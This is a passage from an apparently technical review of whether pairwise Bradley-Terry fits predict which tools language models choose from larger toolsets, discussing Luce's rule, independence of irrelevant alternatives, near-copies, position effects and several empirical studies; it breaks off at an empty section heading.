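The effect is larger in GPT-4.1's test with two identical tools. GPT-4.1 used at least one of them correctly in 81.0% of cases. Combined with the two usage rates, this means that it used both in 12.8% of cases, only the first in 67.4% and only the second in 0.8%. Counting only single calls raises the first tool's share from 86% to 99%. An evaluator who records single and double calls separately can fit the Bradley-Terry model with and without the double calls and see whether the misfit remains.

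## Do pairwise fits predict choices from larger toolsets?

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairwise choices also predicts how often a language model will choose each tool from a longer list. Nobody seems to have published a test of these predictions for tools, and the closest evidence is mixed. Strong preferences between parameter schemas mostly carry over from pairs to lists of five, but a preference between two descriptions can reverse when a third tool is added.

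### From pairs to longer lists

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice rule that extends Bradley-Terry to any toolset. Each tool keeps its strength s, and its share of the choices from a toolset S is

P(A from S) = s_A / (sum of the strengths of all tools in S).

With two tools, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the strengths fitted to pairs determine its predictions for every longer list. If A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 60%, strengths of 3.5, 1.5 and 1 fit both results, and A should get 3.5/6, or 58%, of the choices when all three are offered. The ten strengths fitted to o4-mini's choices add up to about 70, and the assertive description accounts for 45 of that total. The rule therefore predicts that o4-mini would pick the assertive description about 64% of the time from a list of all ten.

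Dividing A's share by B's cancels the sum and leaves s_A / s_B, so the ratio of their shares is 3.5 to 1.5 in every toolset that contains both. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, a new tool takes choices from the existing tools in proportion to their shares. If a tool D with strength 6 joins the three above, it takes half of all choices, and A, B and C each lose half of their share. Conversely, a language model that satisfies IIA exactly and picks every tool at least occasionally must follow Luce's rule.

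Some authors use "independence from irrelevant alternatives" for a condition weaker than Luce's rule. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), for example, treats it as equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. If A is chosen over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, strong transitivity requires A to be chosen over C at least 70% of the time, while Luce's rule requires about 78%. A share of 75% would therefore satisfy strong transitivity but violate Luce's rule.

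### A perfect fit that predicts badly

Suppose a language model ranks three tools A, B, C on half of its trials and C, B, A on the other half, and always picks the highest-ranked tool on offer. Each tool then wins half of its trials against each of the others. A Bradley-Terry model with three equal strengths fits these results perfectly, and Luce's rule predicts that each tool will get a third of the choices when all three are offered. But the language model picks A half the time, C half the time, and never B, because B always ranks second.

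More pairwise trials would not reveal the error, because a model that picks at random also splits every pair 50/50, and it does pick each of the three tools a third of the time. Mixtures of rankings, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes as a replacement for a single utility, have the same problem. An equal mixture of two opposite rankings and an equal mixture of all six possible rankings both give 50% in every pair, so pairwise data cannot distinguish them.

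Pairwise shares do limit a tool's share of choices from a larger set if the choices come from a random utility model. Such a model picks A from three tools only when it draws a ranking with A above both B and C. A's share therefore can't exceed the smaller of its two pairwise shares, and it can't fall below P(A, B) + P(A, C) − 1. In the example with strengths of 3.5, 1.5 and 1, A beats B 70% of the time and C 78% of the time, so its share from all three must lie between 48% and 70%. If A beat each rival 95% of the time, the range would be 90% to 95%. Under any random utility model, pairwise shares therefore predict a clear favourite's share well, but they are much less informative in close contests, where the range can run from 0% to 50%.

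The upper limit is an instance of regularity, the condition that adding a tool never raises another tool's share. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, but a language model may violate it.

Pooling requests can also make the prediction wrong. In the invented example below, the language model follows Luce's rule exactly within each half of the requests, but the tools' strengths differ between the halves.

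| Requests | A over B in a pair | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Second half | 67% | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Pooled | 38% | 34% | 21% | 45% |

B easily beats A when only those two are available. When C is added, A is chosen more often than B, because C replaces B on the requests where B was strong. An agent's tools could behave like this if, for example, C had a field that half of the requests needed.

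*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives a related example that pools two people's choices with equal weight. Option x gets 45% of choices against y but 55% when z is added, so it loses the pair and wins the triple. Pooling explains the change of winner but not the rise in x's share, because adding z raises that share by 10 points for each person separately.

### Copies of a tool

The best-known objection to Luce's rule, from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book, concerns options that are nearly the same. In the version that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe, a traveller offered any two of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train takes each half the time. Luce's rule predicts that the traveller will take the train a third of the time when all three are running. But a traveller who cares only about the choice between bus and train would still take the train half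 the time, and each bus a quarter of the time. *Debreu's choice model* calls this a substitution effect, since the extra bus takes passengers only from the other bus.

Public tool registries are full of near-copies, so the difference could be large for tools. Suppose a model picks A over B half the time, and 20 other developers publish copies of B. Under Luce's rule, the model would pick A from a list of all 22 less than 5% of the time. If B and its copies only split B's original share, the model would still pick A half the time.

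Tversky's 1972 model of elimination by aspects allows for copies. The chooser picks an aspect that some of the options have, such as a `cc` field, and is more likely to pick an important one. It then drops every option that lacks the aspect and repeats the process until one option remains. Two copies share all their aspects, so they stay or drop out together, and if only copies remain, the chooser picks one at random. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the multinomial logit model, which has the same form as Luce's rule, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

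Luce's rule and elimination by aspects predict different results when a copy of B is added to a choice between A and B. Under Luce's rule, the log-odds of A over the original B stay the same. Under elimination by aspects, the copy takes half of the original B's share and none of A's, so the odds double and the log-odds rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. Pairwise choices can't distinguish the two theories, because both predict the same probabilities for every pair.

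### The same edits with two, three and five tools

The most direct evidence on tools comes from experiments Li and colleagues ran in August and September 2026. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, creating an issue in a code repository, and creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the repository). Each comparison changed one field of the listing: the server name, tool name, description or parameter schema.

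Each field had two versions. Names and schemas used either a form common in the registries or a rarer one. Descriptions were either a brief statement of the tool's function or a fuller text that also explained the parameters. Each pair had one tool with each version. Lists of three had one or two tools with the common or fuller version, and lists of five had two or three. The tools otherwise differed only in a random two-letter suffix on the server name, so every longer list contained near-copies.

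For each model, task and field, Li and colleagues ran 100 trials with two tools, 300 with three and 1,000 with five, using 50 requests and rotating the order of the list. They analysed the choices with a conditional logit, which here is Luce's rule with a term for position:

P(tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j).

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has the common or fuller version and 0 if not, and γ_i is the effect of its place in the list. β is therefore the log-odds of choosing the common or fuller version over the other, after adjusting for position. Li and colleagues estimated β separately for each list length. If Luce's rule holds, the estimates should differ only by sampling error, so comparing them is a partial test of IIA, although the experiment had another purpose.

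#### Parameter schemas

Preferences between schemas mostly held in longer tool lists. With three tools, 22 of the 28 finite estimates were positive with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. In two further cases, the model picked a tool with the common schema in every trial, so there was no finite estimate. With five tools, Li and colleagues tested only the email and order tasks, and all ten estimates were positive.

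The size of the effect varied more than its direction. In the email task, Claude's coefficient fell from 4.56 with three tools to 3.15 with five, while GPT's rose from 4.13 to 5.17. These differences matter little for predicting choices when a preference is strong. If two of five tools have the common schema, we calculate that Claude would pick one of those two in 98% of trials with a coefficient of 4.56 and in 94% with a coefficient of 3.15, ignoring the effect of position.

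The ordinary pairs give little information about the size of these preferences, because all five email estimates from them are too imprecise to exclude zero. Li and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on email pairs, with 1,600 trials per model, in which the two tools differed in all four fields. It gave usable schema coefficients for three models, which allow a rough prediction of the choices from five tools.

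| Model | Schema coefficient in pairs | Predicted share of the common schema, two of five tools | Share implied by the coefficient fitted to those lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.92 | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.16 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 | 98% | 97% |

We calculated the shares ourselves, without including position. The agreement is encouraging, but the test is easy because any coefficient above 3.5 implies a share above 95%.

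A preference for a schema can also appear with three tools but not in pairs. When Gemini had to place an order, it picked the tool with separate fields, the common form, in 44% of pairwise trials, which is within sampling error of 50%. With three tools, its coefficient for the same edit was 2.51, and the confidence interval excluded zero. By our calculation, that implies Gemini would pick the only tool with separate fields among three about 86% of the time.

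#### Position

When models chose between two tools, the tools' position hid most of the models' other preferences. All five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials when two order tools differed only in their server or tool names. Claude also picked the first tool every time when only the descriptions differed, and Qwen picked it every time regardless of which field differed. Only two of the 20 pairwise coefficients for the email task had confidence intervals that excluded zero.

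An evaluator who fitted strengths to such pairs would find most tools about equal and predict equal shares in longer lists. That prediction would sometimes be wrong. Claude's coefficient for the more common server name was exactly zero in pairs but 1.35 with five email tools. However, the longer lists also had three to ten times as many trials, which made small effects easier to detect. The results don't show how much of the difference came from the extra trials and how much from the extra tools.

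Position mattered less when the two tools differed in all four fields. In that experiment, the four models with precise estimates had position effects of 0.71 to 2.46, smaller than their schema effects. Real tools usually differ in several fields, so a round robin of them may be more informative than the single-field pairs suggest.

#### Descriptions

The effect of giving a tool a fuller description depended on how many competing tools also had one. The table gives the coefficients for the email task. It omits Qwen because position determined Qwen's three-tool choices and its other estimates were all imprecise.

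| Model | One of two tools has the fuller description | One of three | Two of three | Two of five | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.22† | 2.17 | 0.35† | 1.15 | 0.06† |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.59 | 3.50 | −1.83 | 2.12 | −0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.97† | 3.86 | 0.00† | 1.43 | −0.37† |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00† | −0.02† | 0.01† | 0.24† | −0.01† |

† The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

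GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all favoured tools with fuller descriptions when a minority of the tools had them. When a majority had them, the preference disappeared for GPT and DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. Averaging over the two kinds of list hides this pattern. For example, Gemini's overall coefficient of 0.55 with three tools suggests a weak preference for fuller descriptions, which is not how it chose in either kind of list.

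### Gemini's choice of email tool

Gemini is the only model in the table with a precise pairwise estimate, so its choices allow a worked prediction. Its pairwise coefficient of 1.59 means that a tool with the fuller description has e^1.59, or about 4.9, times the strength of a tool with the brief one. If two of three tools have the fuller description, Luce's rule gives those two a combined share of

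(2 × 4.9) / (2 × 4.9 + 1) = 91%.

The coefficient fitted to Gemini's actual choices from such lists is −1.83, so a fuller tool has 0.16 times the strength of the brief one. The fuller tools' combined share is then 0.32/1.32, or 24%, and Gemini would pick the brief tool about three times in four. The same calculation, again leaving out position, gives the following shares for the other lists.

| Tools with the fuller description | Combined share predicted from pairs | Combined share implied by the fitted coefficient | Combined share under random choice |
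|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 71% | 94% | 33% |
| Two of three | 91% | 24% | 67% |
| Two of five | 77% | 85% | 40% |
| Three of five | 88% | 46% | 60% |

The pairwise results predict choices better than assuming equal shares when the fuller description is in the minority, but worse when it is in the majority. A developer who relied on them would expect a fuller description to help in all four lists, and would be wrong about two of them.

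Position can't explain the reversal. Li and colleagues rotated the lists, so a strong position effect would pull both the 91% and the 24% towards the 67% expected from random choice, but could not move either past it. Sampling error is also an unlikely cause, because one coefficient's confidence interval is entirely above zero and the other's is entirely below.

The near-copies in the lists could account for part of it. If Gemini treated identical descriptions as one option and then picked among the copies at random, the two tools with the fuller description would split the 83% that one of them gets in a pair. That would lower the coefficient by 0.69, from 1.59 to 0.90, but the fitted value is −1.83. When only one of three tools has the fuller description, the other two would split their share, which would raise the coefficient by 0.69, to 2.28. The fitted value is 3.50. Splitting between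 copies therefore shifts the coefficient in the right direction in both cases, but not far enough to match the fitted values.

Splitting predicts some other results better. For lists in which two of five tools have the fuller description, it predicts a coefficient of 2.00 for Gemini, close to the fitted 2.12. It also predicts a gap of 1.39 between the two kinds of three-tool list and 0.81 between the two kinds of five-tool list. GPT's gaps were 1.82 and 1.09, so splitting between copies might explain most of GPT's pattern. Gemini's gaps were much larger, at 5.33 and 2.67.

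Another task allows a test of Luce's rule without fitted coefficients. When one of three tools for creating an issue had a fuller description than the others, Gemini picked it in 93.3% of trials. When two of the three had the fuller description, Gemini picked one of those two in only 84.0%. Under Luce's rule, replacing a brief description with a fuller one must raise the combined share of the tools with fuller descriptions, even with position effects, as long as those effects are the same for every list. Ignoring position, the share should have risen to about 98%. The drop is about 2.6 standard errors if the trials are independent.

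In the same task, Luce's rule predicted the effect of server names on GPT's choices well. When one of the three tools had the more common server name, GPT picked that tool in 95.3% of trials. From this, the rule predicts a share of 98.8% when two of the three tools have that name, and the actual share was 99.3%.

No single correction for the make-up of the list would fix all of these predictions. In the email task, server names had the opposite pattern to descriptions: their coefficients were larger when most tools had the common name. Claude's was 0.00 when one of three tools had it and 2.88 when two did. In lists of five, DeepSeek's rose from −0.78 to 1.01. Penalising whichever version was in the majority would improve the predictions for descriptions but worsen those for server names.

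### Adding an option that should not matter

A more direct test of IIA adds one option to a pair and checks whether the odds between the original two change. Buchanan and Foster did this with twelve language models choosing between investment portfolios. The third portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both others, so it gave no reason to change the choice between them.

The twelve models' choices between pairs of tools were almost free of cycles. The fraction of testable triads that were consistent ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models. The same models scored between 0.122 and 0.920 on an index of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), where 1 means that adding tools did not change the odds between the original two at all.

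An index value of I means the odds changed by a factor of 2/I − 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o both had no cycles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503, so adding a clearly worse portfolio multiplied or divided the odds between the other two by about 3. GPT-4o scored 0.301, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.6. We calculated these factors ourselves, treating an average over many comparisons as if it were one comparison. Models with strong position effects tended to have the lowest scores, even though Buchanan and Foster corrected for position.

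They conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects the choice only when the options are nearly equal in value. Equivalent tools are often nearly equal, so the instability could affect tool choice.

#### The Jev study

In the largest test of IIA, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model. Jev reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main measurements. Jev classified banking questions, requests to an assistant and news articles, so one option was always right, and none of the tasks involved calling tools.

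For each text, they measured the log-odds between the right label and the wrong label that Jev ranked highest. They then added a third label and measured again, with the labels in every order. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so they also repeated the calls and subtracted that variation from the result. The analysis covers the 647 texts on which Jev gave both labels a probability of at least 5%.

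On the two main data sets, every kind of added label changed the log-odds by more than the repeat variation, which was 0.15 to 0.17. The typical change was between 0.20 and 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. If language models react to tool lists in the same way, the calendar and file tools in an agent's toolset could alter its choice between two email tools.

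The effect grew steadily with the number of options. When the added options were unrelated labels, the typical change was 0.26 for 4 options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A change of 1 could move a probability of 70% as low as 46% or as high as 86%. The choices were more stable than the probabilities. On the banking questions, adding one label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or in 15% if the new label was a paraphrase of the wrong label.

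The paraphrase was a test of how Jev treats copies.

| | Right label | Wrong label and its paraphrase together |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | the rest |
| Luce's prediction for the right label | about 49% | |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | split equally |
| Actual result | 64.0% | 36.0%, of which the paraphrase got 12.4% |

The right label lost almost none of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase took only about a third of the share it split with the original wrong label, while elimination by aspects predicts half. The log-odds of the right label over the original wrong label rose by 0.365, about halfway between the 0 predicted by Luce's model and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. Neither theory fits, and a model of tool choice may also need to treat near-copies as partial substitutes.

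Rajput and colleagues also tested a remedy: asking a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options then changed the log ratio of the scores by less than 0.02. However, picking the highest-scoring option was right 8.7 percentage points less often than having the model choose from the ordinary list. The remedy might work even less well for equivalent tools, because "yes" is the right answer for all of them.

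Of two smaller models, Kev-4B came close to satisfying IIA, with typical changes of 0.01 to 0.03. It scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. The other, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is a language model that reads all the options in one prompt. It was much less stable than Jev, with changes of 0.70 to 1.10. A language model choosing tools also reads the whole list in one prompt, so it resembles Qwen3.5-4B-Base in this respect.

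#### Workplace actions

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* describes a benchmark that is closer to what agents do. The benchmark is an example in the documentation for PrefGraph, a software package for analysing choices. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, chose among five possible actions in each of five workplace settings, such as routing a support ticket or screening a job application. The benchmark used 50 cases with five system prompts each, and offered all ten pairs of actions plus five of the ten possible sets of three.

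At temperature 0, a single ranking of the five actions could explain all 15 choices in 74% to 92% of the combinations of case and prompt, depending on the setting. Adding a third action reversed the preference between two others 37 times, or in about 3% of the 1,250 sets of three by our count. Job applications accounted for 15 of these reversals and content moderation for 9.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini preferred a phone screen to putting the candidate on hold, but it chose the hold when rejection was also an option. The documentation attributes many of the reversals to a compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes the middle one more attractive. A round robin can't reveal this effect because a pair has no middle option.

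The number of calls at temperature 0 equals the number of lists, so each list ran only once, in one order, and position effects may explain some of the reversals. The actions also do different things, and in many cases one is clearly the best. Reversals could be more common among equivalent tools, or less common if none of those tools is an extreme option.

### From pairs to 12 and 24 options

The closest thing to a full test of pairwise prediction comes from text classification. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it the right label paired with each wrong label in turn, then combined the pairwise odds under Luce's rule to predict its answers when all 12 or 24 labels were on the list.

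The pairs predicted accuracy well, with errors of 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points across six combinations of model version and label set. But the predicted probability of the right label was off by an average of 9 to 23 points. For example, one version was right 86.0% of the time with 12 department labels, against a prediction of 82.8%, but the average error in the probability was 22 points.

Pairwise choices can therefore identify the winner well but predict shares poorly. For equivalent tools, the shares matter more, because no tool is the correct choice and a developer wants to know how often the model will pick each one. Accuracy is also a lenient standard, because errors in opposite directions on different texts cancel out. In 22% to 38% of Laya's errors on the full list, the right label had won all its pairs, so those errors arose only when all the options appeared together.

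### How to score a pairwise fit on tools

Several studies vary the number of tools available to an agent, but they measure whether the agent succeeds. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) found that changing the visible tools can greatly change task success even when the task and model stay the same. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one tool from lists of different lengths, and found that it picked the right tool less often when shown too many. Neither study measures which of several suitable tools a model picks or uses pairwise choices to predict choices from larger sets.

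A test on equivalent tools could run as follows.

1. Choose ten tools and split the requests at random into two halves. Run the round robin on the first half.
2. Fit a Bradley-Terry model with a position term. Before running any longer lists, record the predicted shares for a random sample of the 120 possible sets of three and the 252 sets of five.
3. Add some lists that are likely to cause trouble, such as lists with near-copies and lists in which most tools share a feature.
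4. Run all of these lists on the second half of the requests, rotating the order. Run the pairs again on the same requests, to see how much of the error comes from new requests and how much from longer lists.
5. Compare the predicted and actual shares for each list.

The round robin can't supply position terms for longer lists, because a pair has no third, fourth or fifth place. The evaluator has to estimate them from other long lists and leave those lists out of the scoring. Lists of identical tools would be convenient for this but might exaggerate the effect, since position often matters most when the model has no other reason to choose.

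Total variation distance, which Blankenstein and colleagues used to measure departures from equal shares, can also score these predictions. It is the fraction of picks that would have to switch to another tool for the prediction to be correct. Log loss, the average of −ln(predicted share of the tool that the model picked), penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The loss is 2.4 when the model picks a tool with a predicted share of 9%, and 1.1 when the predicted share is one third.

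Both scores need something to be compared with. The obvious baseline is to predict equal shares for all tools, and the pairwise prediction sometimes did worse than that on Gemini's email lists. Measuring the same list a second time shows the best score anyone could expect, since sampling error affects even a perfect prediction. With 200 independent trials and five equally popular tools, we calculate that this error would be about 6 percentage points in total variation.

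The evaluator should also test IIA for a few pairs by comparing the odds between the two tools when they are offered alone and when they are part of a longer list. To detect a change of 0.3 in the log-odds with 80% power, we estimate that the evaluator needs about 700 trials of the pair alone. The longer list needs more trials because only picks of those two tools count. If each tool gets 20% of the choices from a list of five, that list needs about 1,750 trials.

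If Luce's rule predicts badly, the next step is to test whether a richer model does better. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a family of models in which each of the other options present can raise or lower a tool's utility. A negative term can represent competition between similar tools, and a term that depends on two other options together can represent a compromise effect. For ten tools, the simplest version adds 90 terms, one for each tool's effect on each other tool. Pairwise choices can't determine these terms, because each pair gives only one log-odds, which combines both tools' utilities with their effects on each other. The evaluator would also have to fit the richer model to some of the three-tool lists, then compare it with Luce's rule on lists not used to fit either model.

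## What do the failures say about utilities behind tool choice?

A Bradley-Terry model can fail on tool choices for several reasons, and only some are evidence against a stable utility. The language model may have one utility per tool but choose more noisily than Bradley-Terry allows. It may switch between several rankings. Its utilities may change with how someone asks the question or with the other tools in the list. Or it may have no utilities and follow a rule, such as taking the first tool unless another fits the request better. Most of the direct evidence comes from choices between things other than tools, but the published tool results are detailed enough to rule out some of these explanations for particular models.

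### One utility plus noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent utilities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility on each trial is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the draws are independent, the share for A over B is

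P(A, B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triads were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin tossing. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

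Their accuracy score measures only whether the utilities predict the right winner. For o4-mini, a Bradley-Terry model predicts nearly all the winners correctly but gets many of the shares badly wrong, and the accuracy score would barely reflect those errors. The low rate of cycles could miss them too, because outcomes of very unequal appeal rarely form cycles even when the margins fit poorly.

The test of strong transitivity in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young) assumes the same noise for every item. The paper counts the Thurstonian fits among the models this test rejects, but the test doesn't apply to them because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own σ. When noise is unequal, choices based on a single utility only have to satisfy moderate transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap in means between A and C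 is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while the noise term √(σ_A² + σ_C²) is at most the sum of the other two noise terms. A's standardised lead over C (the gap divided by the noise term) is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two leads. The test does apply to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits the same kind of model to 500 concepts but fixes every σ at 1.

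### Several rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from a mixture of rankings. On each trial, the model draws component k with probability π_k and then chooses by that component's scores θ, except that with probability α_k it tosses a coin. The share for item i over item j is

P(i, j) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × 1/(1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))].

With one component and no coin tossing, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

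They fitted the mixture to the choices from their transitivity test, which covered 50 items in each of four tasks. The effective number of components ranged from one to nearly five. To check for overfitting, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those pairs from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

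A component need not represent a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third by population in two components and 41st in the dominant one. This looks like confusion about Denver, as Chawla and colleagues describe it. They suggest that the components on moral questions reflect competing values. But they also say that no evidence beyond the choices themselves has yet validated any component, and that their model can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

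Some of their results also don't fit the mixture account. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture had a single component, and a single component of this kind always satisfies strong transitivity. Yet the model's choices fell short of strong transitivity by about 8 percentage points more than chance would explain, one of the largest excesses in the study. Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas also had one component and an excess of about 3 points. Something other than a mixture of rankings must cause these excesses, such as details that matter only when two particular items are compared.

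The mixture is also harder to test on tools. Fifty items give 1,225 pairwise shares, far more than the 254 free numbers in a five-component mixture. Ten tools give only 45 shares, and by our count a four-component mixture has 43 free numbers. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well, but five less well.

### What o4-mini's choices rule out

o4-mini's three shares (58% for the combined edit over the maintained description, 98% for the maintained description over the original, and 55% for the combined edit over the original) rule out equal noise. We find that they don't rule out a single utility with unequal noise. If the combined edit's utility varies enormously from trial to trial, it usually lands either above both rivals or below both, and the model predicts shares of about 56%, 98% and 56%.

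An earlier calculation showed that two rankings, one with the combined edit first and one with it last, give 56%, 100% and 56%. For a list of all three descriptions, both explanations also predict that the combined edit gets about 56% of choices and the maintained description about 43% or 44%. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

Adding a fourth description rules out independent noise in o4-mini's utilities. The lengthened description and the original are about equally attractive to o4-mini, but the combined edit beats the lengthened one 93% of the time and the original only 55%. With independent noise, this is possible only if the original's utility is more than ten times as variable as the combined edit's. The maintained description beats the original 98% of the time, so with the original that variable, the maintained description's mean utility would have to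 be far above the combined edit's. The maintained description would then beat the combined edit, but it loses to it.

A mixture of three rankings comes within about 7 points of all six shares among these four descriptions:

| Ranking, best first | Weight |
|---|---|
| Combined, maintained, lengthened, original | 42% |
| Combined, lengthened, maintained, original | 14% |
| Maintained, original, combined, lengthened | 44% |

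We chose these rankings to fit the data, so the agreement is weak evidence for them. A fairer check uses all ten descriptions and tests the 240 triangle inequalities that every mixture of rankings must satisfy. The shares for o4-mini violate only one, by 1.6 percentage points, which is within sampling error. The pairwise data therefore rule out a single utility with independent noise, but some random utility model could still fit them.

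### Utilities that depend on the question

If a utility lies behind a model's answers, different ways of asking about it should give consistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prices. Six language models read a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and estimated the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also saw two priced offers and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

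Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most $300 for room A, which costs $200, and at most $250 for room B, which costs $180. Room A then leaves a surplus of $100 and room B a surplus of $70, so the model should answer the second question with a $30 price cut for room B. Ford and colleagues fitted the best-fitting set of dollar values, one for each item, and measured how far the answers departed from it. A poor fit could come from the assumption that a dollar is worth the same at every price, but not from a wrong assumption about which features matter, because each item could have any value.

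Five of the six models failed in all nine combinations of domain and preference description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The kind of question affected the size of a preference much more than its direction. When Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

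These are stated amounts, but an agent that calls a tool doesn't state what the tool is worth. Its calls could follow a stable utility even if its ratings of the same tools did not. An evaluator could test this by asking a model to score each tool from 0 to 100 and comparing the scores with its choices in a round robin. If the two disagree, the numbers fitted to its calls describe its calling behaviour but are not a general measure of how much it values each tool.

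Preferences also change with the request when the format of the answer stays the same. Li and colleagues gave five models a choice of tools for creating a pull request. One version had separate fields for the repository's owner and name, and the other had a single field. Half the requests gave the owner and name separately, and the other half gave them as a path with a slash. The table shows each model's coefficient for the separate fields in lists of three.

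| Model | Owner and name given separately | Given as one path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.82 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.47 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.07 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 6.05 | −1.01 |

The preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen. The tools and task were the same, so a fixed utility for each tool can't explain the change, but a separate utility for each combination of tool and request can. Depending on the request in this way is not necessarily a fault, since a tool that suits one request may be awkward for another.

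Pooling such requests mixes different rankings, with the request determining which ranking applies. This can't fully explain the violations of strong transitivity for jokes and moral dilemmas, because those violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed.

### Utilities that depend on the toolset

The nested logit is the standard way to relax Luce's rule for similar options. It puts them into groups, called nests, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The chance that the model picks from nest N is proportional to

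(Σ s_j^(1/λ))^λ,

where the sum runs over the tools in the nest and s is a tool's strength. Within the nest, each tool's share is proportional to s^(1/λ). If λ is 1, this is Luce's rule. As λ approaches 0, exact copies come to count as a single option.

The results of the paraphrase test on Jev fitted neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects. We calculate that a nested logit reproduces the average shares if λ is about 0.17 and the paraphrase has about 90% of the original wrong label's strength. This is weak evidence for the nested logit, because we fitted two free parameters to only two observed shares. A real test would keep the same λ and predict the shares after a second paraphrase is added to the list.

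Rajput and colleagues found a related effect with options that were similar but not identical. When they added a label resembling the wrong answer to the end of the list, it took probability mainly from the wrong answer. This moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.10, in the direction a nested logit predicts. They did not find the opposite, an attraction effect, in which adding a similar option makes the original more appealing.

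Gemini's choices between tools seem to be inconsistent with every random utility model, including the nested logit. When one of three tools for creating an issue had a fuller description, Gemini picked it 93.3% of the time and one of the two brief tools 6.7% of the time. Under random utility, a particular brief tool can then have higher utility than a particular fuller one in at most 6.7% of draws. With two fuller tools and one brief one, the brief tool must have higher utility than both to be picked, so its share should also be at most 6.7%, but Gemini picked it 16.0% of the time. The argument still holds if each place in the list adds a fixed amount to a tool's utility.

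We picked this gap out of many comparisons, so on its own it could be chance. The email task shows the same pattern much more strongly. Ignoring position, Gemini's coefficients imply that two brief tools together get about 6% of choices against one fuller tool, while one brief tool gets about 76% against two fuller ones. No mixture of rankings can produce both results.

Gemini's email choices look like a moderate preference for fuller descriptions combined with a preference for whichever version is rarer in the list. If we split its coefficients into these two parts, the preference for fuller descriptions is 0.84 in lists of three and 0.79 in lists of five, and the preference for the rarer version is 2.67 and 1.34, respectively. The preference for fuller descriptions is nearly the same in both kinds of list, as we would expect if it depends on the descriptions themselves. In pairs, where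 neither version is rarer, the coefficient was 1.59, so the split isn't exact. The split also fails for server names, where the models favoured the common form more strongly when most tools had it.

### Rules that look like utilities

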